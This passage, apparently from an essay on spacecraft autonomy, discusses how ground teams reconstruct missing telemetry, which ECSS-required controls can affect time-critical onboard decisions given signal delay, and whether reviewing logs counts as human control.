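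The spacecraft can't send back every image or every version of its plan, so another program estimates what is missing. It combines the telemetry with models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and the planner, and compares possible explanations for the data. The method resembles Livingstone's diagnosis, but it runs on the ground and can work with continuous quantities.

Suppose the craft reports no plumes. There may have been none, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. With invented numbers, say that a plume is visible on 30% of passes, that a working detector finds 90% of visible plumes, and that there is a 2% chance of a threshold so high that it finds none. A working detector then reports nothing on 73% of passes. If the passes are independent, the probability of a bad threshold after n reports of nothing is:

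p = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.73ⁿ)

The probability is still under 3% after one pass but rises to about 32% after ten, which might justify using scarce radio time to send a full image for people to inspect.

The answer depends heavily on the 30% figure, which could be badly wrong on a first visit. Building the models also takes a lot of work, which helped keep Livingstone out of regular use. Rossi and colleagues warn that teams are less likely to adopt a tool if they have to write new models for it, so their plan-reconstruction tool mostly reuses the planner's models.

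The study recommends including an "autonomy engineer" in both planning and analysis, a role much like Perseverance's OBP Chair. The Perseverance team could end that role after six months because the rover's planner has limited choices and the team practises nearly every day. A Neptune team might go months between flybys, so it would have more reason to keep the autonomy engineer.

### Which controls still work

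The European standard requires that ground teams be able to turn each autonomous function on or off, change its settings without replacing software, and load new software. In normal operation, a function they have turned off must stay off until they turn it back on.

ECSS also says that a mission must not depend on people reacting in less than a set number of hours, even in critical phases. Each mission chooses the number. For deep-space craft, the standard suggests that normal operations typically continue without contact for ten days plus the longest solar conjunction. The standard therefore assumes that nobody will be available to correct an urgent decision.

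The table shows which controls could affect a decision that takes ten seconds when a signal takes an hour to arrive:

| Control | Can it affect this decision? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Yes, if the rule is already on board | The software must know the craft's true state |
| Resource floors | Yes, if the limit is already on board | The measurement must be right, and stopping must be safe |
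| Disabling the autonomy | Only if other onboard software does it | A command from Earth arrives too late |
| Safe mode | Yes, if the craft enters it by itself | The craft must be able to wait for help |
| New software | No | It can only change later decisions |

Forbidden actions are the most widely useful of the limits that ground teams set, and the runtime checkers that guard learned controllers enforce them in flight. Resource floors need more care because enforcing one can cause a crash, for example if a lander stops its engine to save fuel. A rover that stops driving to save its battery only loses some distance.

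Either the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection could turn off Remote Agent. At Neptune, a command to turn off a planner would take more than four hours to arrive, but it could still prevent the next day's mistakes if the spacecraft had simpler software to take over.

The standard requires automatic entry into safe mode to be on by default, with a safeguard, such as a second command, against turning it off by accident. Ground teams decide when the spacecraft leaves safe mode, so entering it returns control to them if the spacecraft can wait for their decision.

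New software is the slowest control but also the most powerful, because it can change the rules or remove the planner altogether. A fix that takes months is still worthwhile for Perseverance, which has been on Mars for years, but a lander with only one descent must receive it before that descent begins.

### Is reviewing a decision a form of control?

An opponent of autonomy could object that reading a log doesn't give ground teams control of the spacecraft. If a lander releases its parachute too early, the team can't undo the release, however well the log explains it. The objection holds for any single decision that nobody can reverse.

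Supporters can argue that people exercised control earlier, when they set the limits, but this holds only if those people would accept everything within the limits. Teams have always controlled distant spacecraft largely in advance. Cassini's team finished its commands well before they ran, and a signal to cancel one would have taken more than an hour to reach Saturn. A team using a planner, however, knows only what the plan permits and not which commands will run, as Cassini's team did.

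Limits can almost entirely prevent Perseverance's planner from doing serious harm, since the worst schedule they permit would usually waste a sol. Safe limits would be much harder to set for software that could choose its own engine burns, because people would have to rule out every dangerous burn, even in situations they hadn't thought of. Limits can also fail when the software is wrong about the spacecraft's state, as Schiaparelli's parachute rule did.

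Reviewing what a spacecraft did gives people control over decisions that recur. If Perseverance runs an observation at a bad time, the team can narrow that observation's window in the next plan. JPL also gave the planner more freedom in its second release after seeing how the rover behaved under the first. A lander's team cannot repeat a landing with the same craft, so it has to find badly set limits in simulation.
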